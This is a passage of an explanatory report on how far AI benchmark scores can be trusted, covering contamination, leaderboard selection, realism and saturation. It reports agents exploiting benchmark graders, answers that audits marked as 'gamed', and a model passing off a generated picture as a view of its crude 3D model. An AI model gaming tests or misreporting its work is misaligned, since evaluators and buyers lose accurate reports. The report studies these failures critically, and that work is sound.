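The test also shows what a model can recall when another model presses it for details, which is different from what it uses in an ordinary trial. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model remembered, so readers can't use the results to correct any model's score. Failing to extract a fix also wouldn't prove that the model hadn't seen it.

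Better evidence that memory affects scores comes from the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The transcript shows the model recalling that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and deciding to include it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but memory's effect on the score could be smaller or larger. GPT-5.2 may have passed some of the others by guessing a predictable name, and memory may also have helped it with tasks that weren't impossible.

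OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete fix there.

Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, but Anthropic suspected that contamination had inflated the result. The contest took place in February 2025, and the model's training data included public web pages up to May of that year. Anthropic tries to remove test material from its training data, but says this is "not an exact science".

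### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and then choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

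To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of the same model without telling the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, but that conflict of interest doesn't easily explain why identical copies scored differently.

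A company that published the score of 1069 would gain 17 points from luck alone. The 95% margins on these scores were about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high, or two standard errors. With ten versions, it would be about 17 points too high.

Messing estimated the gain for 27 versions at 56 points, or 32 with a better-designed evaluation pipeline. That estimate comes from only 4,676 votes shared among all the models, so each rating was probably less certain than at a real launch. More votes per model would reduce the gain that comes from luck.

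Developers have to pick a version somehow, and if the versions really differ, the one that scores best is likely to be better than average. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as if it came from a fresh test, because picking the highest score tends to favor overestimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder had often overestimated the amount of oil.

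The Arena first replied that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this avoided the main point, since a company could still pick the luckiest of dozens of versions. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, argued that the bias fades quickly as new votes come in. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

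Under that rule, a company that tests exactly ten gets no label, although it can expect most of the benefit of testing 27. Also, if the old votes still count, new votes only dilute the bias. After 2,000 lucky votes and 2,000 new ones, about half of the unearned gain would remain. Arena's rules of April 2026 address a different risk by requiring companies to confirm in writing that the model they release is identical to the one Arena tested. If it isn't, Arena removes the score.

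Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to, say, three versions at a time. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) shows that the evidence needed for a claim about the best of several private versions grows in proportion to the number tested. A result normally counts as significant if chance would produce it no more than one time in 20. With 27 versions, that threshold becomes one in 540. Readers can't apply this correction unless the company registers its versions in advance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) extends the correction from the top score to every place on a leaderboard.

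Companies can also train on what the Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The model had adapted to the kind of question in the test without memorising any answers, so a search for copied test items would not detect the problem.

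### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. After each successful attack, a second coding agent studied the exploit and changed the benchmark to prevent it. BenchJack then searched the new version for another exploit.

The first round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Checking only the original exploits would have made the repairs look successful. When the agent and the grader work in the same environment, fixing one exploit leaves others, so the makers have to redesign the benchmark to separate the two.

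The four benchmarks that responded well were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, down from nearly all, and on none of the tasks in WebArena and OSWorld.

A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit. A stronger or more patient attacker might still find one. The same coding system, Anthropic's Claude Code, did both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same weakness in both roles. The researchers chose these four benchmarks because the first round had worked on them, so their success rate is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. Even when the rate of cheating is low, the makers need to confirm that correct work still passes, because a grader that rejected everything would also be impossible to cheat.

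### Private tasks and fresh tasks

Even a perfect grader can't stop a model from using memorised answers. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. OpenAI recommends benchmarks with privately written tasks, such as its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It admits that this takes a lot of resources.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in FrontierMath, and it doesn't fix a weak grader. The secrecy is rarely complete, because some models run only on their developer's servers. To test one, an evaluator must send the questions to the developer and trust it not to keep them for training.

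Another remedy is to replace the tasks regularly, as the benchmarks LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But later models may have trained on that question, as may have happened with the 2025 AIME. Each new set also differs a little in difficulty, so scores may rise from one version to the next because the questions are easier. The benchmark's makers can check for this by running an older model on both sets.

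New questions have had less time for review, so their answer keys may contain more of the faults that audits find. New questions also don't help if the agent can look up the answers during the test or learn them from feedback. Shao and colleagues warn that an agent can work out a benchmark's hidden target if it repeatedly receives feedback on its performance.

### Checking scores after the fact

Evaluators can also recheck results that a benchmark has already recorded. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to each recorded pass. They reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, traced the agent's answers back to work in the transcript, compared the agent's final report with what had happened, and ran the task five times to see if the result held.

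They applied the checks to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to five on Terminal-Bench:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Passed all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |
| Passed the grader and repeat-run checks | 34 (40%) | 90 (50%) |
| Tasks with untraceable answers, by agent | 10% to 51% | 5% to 12% |

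A pass can fail the audit without being fake, so the 77% of passes that failed on Agents' Last Exam were not necessarily all fake. A pass fails the first check if the grader can't run again offline, which may have nothing to do with the agent. It fails the last check if the agent did the work properly once but not every time. On Terminal-Bench, inconsistent results were the main cause of failure and affected 68 of the 180 passes.

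The check on where answers came from looks for shortcuts. It marks a result as "gamed" if the task required a computation and the output contains a correct value that the agent neither computed nor read anywhere. On Agents' Last Exam, it marked about 10% of Claude Opus 5's tasks and 51% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as gamed. The researchers read the transcripts behind all 49 of these verdicts for GPT-5.6 Sol and all 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agreed with every one.

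Sediqin and colleagues say that calling an answer untraceable means only that they found no computation behind it, not that the agent intended to deceive. A strong model might do a short calculation without writing it down, so an untraceable answer isn't proof of cheating. Terminal-Bench may have lower rates because many of its tasks ask for working code, which leaves fewer values to copy or invent. The check doesn't look for code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the tests.

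The researchers also tested how much the check misses by planting correct answers in transcripts it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 planted answers that had no source in the transcript, but only two of 45 that a program in the transcript wrote out as though it had calculated them.

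## Comparisons with practitioners' real work

An evaluation can have correct answer keys, fair tests, enough trials and no shortcuts, and still be of little use because nobody needs its tasks done. Researchers have to compare the tasks with real work to find out whether anyone does. Some have surveyed what benchmarks contain, while others have asked practitioners whether they would use outputs that passed the tests, or have built new evaluations from jobs that professionals do.

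People call an evaluation impractical because its tasks don't resemble anyone's work, or because it is too expensive or slow to run. More realistic tasks often make an evaluation harder to run, since an expert usually has to grade them.

### What benchmarks contain

In the broadest survey, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, and 28.5% used only invented tasks. The rest mostly used exam-style questions or partly real tasks, such as shopping on a mock website with requests collected from real people.

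Even the real-world group is less realistic than it sounds. The review's example, writing a database query from a request in plain English, is a small part of an analyst's job.

Many benchmarks also lacked a clear definition of what they were meant to measure. About 78% had a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether the tasks represent the ability well.

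Benchmark designers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from easily available datasets, and another 27% included some items chosen this way. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from the AIME, an exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle numbers that are harder to work with. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

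These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out the benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves, which include several of the most realistic ones.

For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues read about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They began with one well-known critical paper and followed its citations in both directions. This is a good way to collect complaints, but it can't show how common any fault is, because the sample leaves out work by researchers who were satisfied with their benchmarks.

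Blagec and colleagues compared what clinicians said they wanted from AI with the clinical datasets available for testing it. Most of the datasets didn't meet those needs, and there were no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that recognised collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. A hospital would want such a model for untreated patients, who have no drain.

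For law, the review cites an argument rather than an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor object that professional exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at", and point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't measure how much worse a model that passes the exam would be at legal work, which would require showing that work to practitioners.

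### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

The most direct comparison is in programming. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

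METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and asked the maintainers to review it as they would any other contribution. They could accept the patch or request changes, and they gave the main reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

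On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a patch for only about 21%. Because the maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, METR divides each acceptance rate by 0.68. This raises the 21% to about 31%, leaving a gap of 24 points between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

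The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the standard error of the 68% is almost 7 points, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 18 points, and if it were 81%, it would grow to about 30. So the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, since the code was already in their projects, which would have made the models look worse by comparison.

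A rejection means different things to a buyer depending on the reason for it. Some patches were false passes because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and a test of bug fixing can reasonably pass those. But it is a mistake to read the score as the share of issues an agent could resolve without help.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. Clearer instructions about style might also have prevented many rejections. But METR made the review easier in one respect by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though they would usually expect a contributor to write tests.

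Differences between models in test scores also did not always match differences in the maintainers' verdicts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 tasks (61 and 63), but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51, but the maintainers accepted nearly the same share of patches from each. Across models in general, METR found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

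METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. But OpenAI's audit, published the month before, had found flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, mostly tests that reject correct code. METR checked its assumption on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found valid code on only one task. A sample that small is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. If the tests do reject many good patches, the models' real acceptance rate is higher than METR estimated.

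The tasks were small. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, and Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. In an earlier study, from 2025, METR's own researchers reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The two studies aren't directly comparable because their tasks, reviewers and models differ.

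METR connects the gap with its early 2025 report that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If maintainers would have sent back half of those solutions, the slowdown is a little less surprising. Both results concern models more than a year old, and maintainers may accept more solutions from newer ones.

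### GDPval: tasks that professionals write

An evaluation can also start from the work people do in their jobs. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through at least three rounds of expert review.

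In one task, the model acts as the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan with every microphone and monitor in the right place. In another, it acts as a supervisor of private investigators and has to combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

Experts in the same occupation grade the 220 public tasks. They see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled results, one of which may be a human professional's, and rank the results. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is rated at least as good as the professional's. The experts can be wrong, and two of them agree on a comparison 71% of the time. Some results also contained clues to their source, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

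This kind of grading is slow. Each comparison took over an hour, and the published results rest on nine comparisons per task for each model. Grading one model this way takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time expert work. OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the graders. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which they agreed with one another, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute.

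At launch, the best model matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which compares models only with one another and gives them chess-style ratings. In November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were Claude Opus 5.5 (1866 points), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856), which are tied because the margins of error are about 26 points. The scale is anchored to a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, and Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it wins about 82% of comparisons against that model. Because the comparisons include no human work, the ratings can't show whether the newest models have passed the professionals, or by how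 much.

Every GDPval task comes with a precise request and all the necessary background, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The tasks also leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. A win rate of 74% therefore doesn't mean that a model could do 74% of the jobs GDPval covers. Brand and Burnham conclude that models with high scores would change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, but wouldn't necessarily be able to replace them. They also found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

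Some of the failures were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A longer prompt, with instructions for the model to inspect its own pages, removed all of them. It also improved the formatting in other ways and raised the win rate by 5 points. Like the maintainers who complained about style, an expert may reject work for a fault that better instructions would have prevented.

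Strong results on clean, difficult problems don't guarantee strong results on office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the same model about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, so it would lose roughly 56% of comparisons with the older model. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so the newer model may have done less work on each task. Even so, a buyer would receive the weaker results and couldn't have predicted this from the mathematics score.

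Experts have written similar tests for single professions. The company Harvey built a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. A panel of three judges checks each result against a list of criteria, and in the current version they also compare it with the source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, since a lawyer couldn't use it. OpenAI's HealthBench uses physician-written criteria for 5,000 health conversations.

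Terminal-Bench-Science shows how experts can write realistic tasks without grading every result. Scientists wrote and reviewed its 70 research workflows, which range from biology to engineering, and each workflow has its own automatic tests. These tests make the benchmark easy to repeat but restrict it to research whose outcome a program can check. All these evaluations measure whether work meets criteria that experts set in advance. They don't measure whether a doctor, lawyer or scientist would use the work, which is similar to what METR asked the maintainers.

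### The Remote Labor Index: jobs that clients paid for

GDPval uses new tasks written to resemble practitioners' work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses past jobs that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The team bought these projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, at an average price of $41. Each project consists of the brief, the files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The team collected 550 projects, of which 240 passed the review. Those 240 took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

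Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's side by side and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Three people judge each project by majority vote. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but comparing this with GDPval's 71% is misleading because almost every project in the first round failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The high agreement therefore shows that the evaluators recognised bad work, but gives little assurance that they would agree about good work. The researchers expect agreement to fall as models improve.

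Those early failures were often obvious. Some agents delivered corrupt files, and others delivered videos that were far too short, such as eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported completion rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

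| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Professionals write them | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it |
| Time per human judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Best score against human work | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

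The two scores differ so much partly because the benchmarks test different work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and research, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of design, video, audio and 3D models, where AI is weaker. Neither covers its whole subject. The Remote Labor Index includes only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or programming that evaluators can't inspect in a web browser.

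The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects improvements in both the models and the software around them. In the newer runs, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, compared with one hour in the original runs, as well as a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But more time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of such improvements.

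An automatic judge also overrated the newer models. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human pass rate. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.33%.

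When success is rare, a judge can inflate a score this much without being wrong very often. If the judge never rejected acceptable work, accepting just one in eight of GPT-5.5's failures would have nearly tripled the score. One such failure was a bathroom design with an attractive picture that was supposed to be a view of the 3D model. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the judge had to open the 3D file, and current agents are bad at operating that kind of software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress.

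### The case for toy tasks

Small, artificial tasks are still useful because they are cheap enough to allow research that would be too expensive with expert graders. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much scores vary by chance. If three people spent 11 minutes each on every result, as in the Remote Labor Index, grading that many trials would take about 17 years of full-time work.

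Running the agents is expensive too. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Claude Fable 5 at $150 per project, or $36,000 for all 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, cites the time and cost of human grading as a reason it is hard to test new agents often. A developer who changes an agent every day can't check those changes with an evaluation that a team can run only a few times a year.

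High costs also keep samples small. In the July scores, Fable 5 completed 38 projects, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but by the standard formula, Fable 5's 15.8% has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is large enough to be convincing, but Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

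Toy tasks are also better for finding out why a model fails. A bad video in the Remote Labor Index may be due to the model being tested or to its tools. In one of the original setups, the agents had to use a separate video generator that was poor at writing text on screen. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had to work without Photoshop, because it doesn't run on Linux. In a small test, a researcher can change one thing at a time. The online shop's engineers could give the agent the same cancellation request with a three-rule policy and then with a thirty-rule one, and any consistent difference in the results would come from the policy.

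Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of separation. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a set format, such as structured data that another program can read. A model may know the answer but lose the point for getting the format wrong. A short test of formatting alone would show how often this happens. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they suggest letting models answer with an expression that the grader calculates, so that arithmetic errors don't count as failures of reasoning.

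Real work is usually harder to grade than a toy task, whose author can decide in advance exactly what counts as success. Experienced maintainers rejected a third of the code that their own projects had accepted, and GDPval's experts disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. More careful grading can reduce this disagreement, but some of it reflects real differences in what people want.

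What researchers learn from toy tasks may not carry over to real work. In programming, agents tend to fail more often on work that takes people longer, and researchers have used this pattern to summarise how capable a model is. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index and didn't find it, a result that even well-designed coding tasks could not have shown. Current models finished some jobs, such as digital art, in minutes when a person would need hours, and failed at others, such as transcribing music, that a skilled person does quickly.

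Some conclusions don't need a realistic task. If the shop's agent breaks the refund policy whenever the policy runs to thirty rules, its engineers have found something to fix, even though Dana is invented. But the shop can't work out how many support staff it will need next year from Dana's cancellation requests, however many it tests.

### Records of real work and tasks written for the purpose

People can build realistic tasks from records of past work or ask practitioners to write new ones. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI favoured having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models. It argues that GitHub issues and code changes came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the accepted code and the tests often don't fit together as a self-contained task.

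The Remote Labor Index suggests that the argument applies less to some records than to others. A freelancer's brief has to make sense to a stranger who will be paid to deliver what it describes, whereas a GitHub issue may be a note between people who already know the project. The Remote Labor Index also has people judge the result instead of relying on the original developer's tests. Even so, it had to discard more than half of the projects it collected, so both kinds of record need a lot of cleaning.

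People who write tasks specifically for a benchmark will include everything the model needs to make the test fair, which removes the work of finding it. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, is designed to restore that work by supplying its 480 tasks with folders full of irrelevant documents, duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how closely these folders resemble those in a real office. The benchmark's developers also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of the profession. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, and it's unclear how much of the remaining 70% is due to the difficulty of the professional work and how much to the effort to make the test hard.

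Some newer coding benchmarks combine the two approaches. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, has 132 private tasks set in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. This builds the standard that METR applied after the fact into the evaluation. The grades still need checking against real maintainers' decisions, and maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches in METR's sample.

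## Scores over time: tests that become too easy

Even an evaluation built from real, well-graded work eventually stops being useful, because models improve while the tasks stay the same. A task that every system passes or every system fails can't help anyone choose between them. Statisticians call these problems ceiling and floor effects.

Suppose ten agents attempt one task. They form 45 possible pairs, and the task separates a pair only if one agent passes and the other fails. If five agents pass, the task separates 25 pairs. If nine pass, it separates nine, and if all ten pass, it separates none. A task is most informative when about half of the systems pass it, so it loses most of its value before the last agent passes. A test's value also depends on which systems someone wants to compare, so the online shop may still learn a lot about cheap agents from a test that is too easy for the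 most expensive ones.

### Improvements that a score can't show

Suppose a new model halves the failure rate on a 500-task benchmark from 4% to 2%, raising the score only from 96% to 98%. By the simple calculation used earlier for comparing two models, the standard error of that gap is 1.08 percentage points and z is about 1.9, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If these are the true failure rates, the comparison would show a significant difference slightly less than half the time.

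The same halving is much easier to detect when models fail more often:

| Failure rate, old and new model | z on 500 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 7.1 | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 4.5 | 200 |
| 4% and 2% | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | 1.3 | 2,320 |

These figures assume one trial per task and that the two models fail independently. If results are published for each task, a paired comparison can be more sensitive. In the best case, the old model also failed all ten tasks that the new model failed, and z rises to 3.2.

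Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%. They say that detecting the smaller rise takes about a hundred times as much data. The formula behind the table gives a factor of only about twelve, because scores near the ceiling vary less by chance. Detecting the smaller rise would still take around 300,000 tasks, far more than most benchmarks have.

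A team can also miss an improvement because its test tasks are too short. According to Anthropic, the code review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because it tested the model on writing code in a single step, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new evaluation for agents.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If those scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

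To measure this, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the gap's standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is:

exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers applied it to 60 text-only benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each that might affect saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, which the researchers count as high saturation.

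The figure of nearly half depends on a choice in the formula. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers replace the number of tasks with its square root, so a 500-task benchmark counts as if it had about 22 tasks. If the best model scores 80% on it and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.90, which is in the highest category. With the full 500 tasks, the index would be 0.10, in the second-lowest category. When the researchers used the full task counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. It also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 20% look as saturated as five tied at 99%.

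Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years, a difference that could be due to chance. In an analysis of all the properties together, age and the number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of the number of tasks is partly built into the index, because more tasks make the standard error smaller and so lower the index for the same spread of scores.

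Expert curation looks the most promising of the protective measures in the study. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still explain some of the difference. Multilingual benchmarks also looked more durable at first, but they were 16 months younger on average. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

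Hiding the test data made no measurable difference either. This comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is still plausible, because secrecy keeps models from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the task.

### How quickly tests run out

FrontierMath was almost unsolved in 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score on Tier 4, the hardest tier, even though nearly all of the benchmark's problems are private. That score covers only 41 problems, because two of the tier's 43 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A later model can't score higher, even if it is much better at mathematics.

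Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose faster. According to OpenAI, the best score went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Opus 5 has since solved nearly all of the repaired version.

Replacing an easy benchmark with a harder one has helped only briefly before. GLUE was a set of nine language tasks on which models came to match or exceed people. In 2019, its makers asked researchers to submit tasks for a successor, SuperGLUE. Bowman and Dahl recount that most of the submissions had to be discarded because a leading model, BERT, already did at least as well as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. By 2021, models had effectively saturated all eight of the tasks on which BERT had done poorly. In *Successful language model evals*, the researcher Jason Wei says people stopped using both benchmarks because it had become hard to show big gains on them.

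The best scores on some newer tests of office work are still well below 100%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which also summarises the company's other benchmarks, gives best scores of 25% on finance, 31% on insurance underwriting and 46% on legal work. Few people have audited these benchmarks as closely as the coding ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to difficulty rather than faults in the tests.

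The most abrupt rise in scores was in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking challenges and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI reported that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In AISI's next round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

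AISI then built harder ranges with the help of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it and that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

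Snorkel AI's leaderboard dates GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, to 26 June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra, which always solved it, to 3 September, only ten weeks later. A range with a single final goal is effectively a one-task test, so scores can jump from the minimum to the maximum and show very little about how much the models improved. Counting the steps a model completes along the way would give a finer measure.

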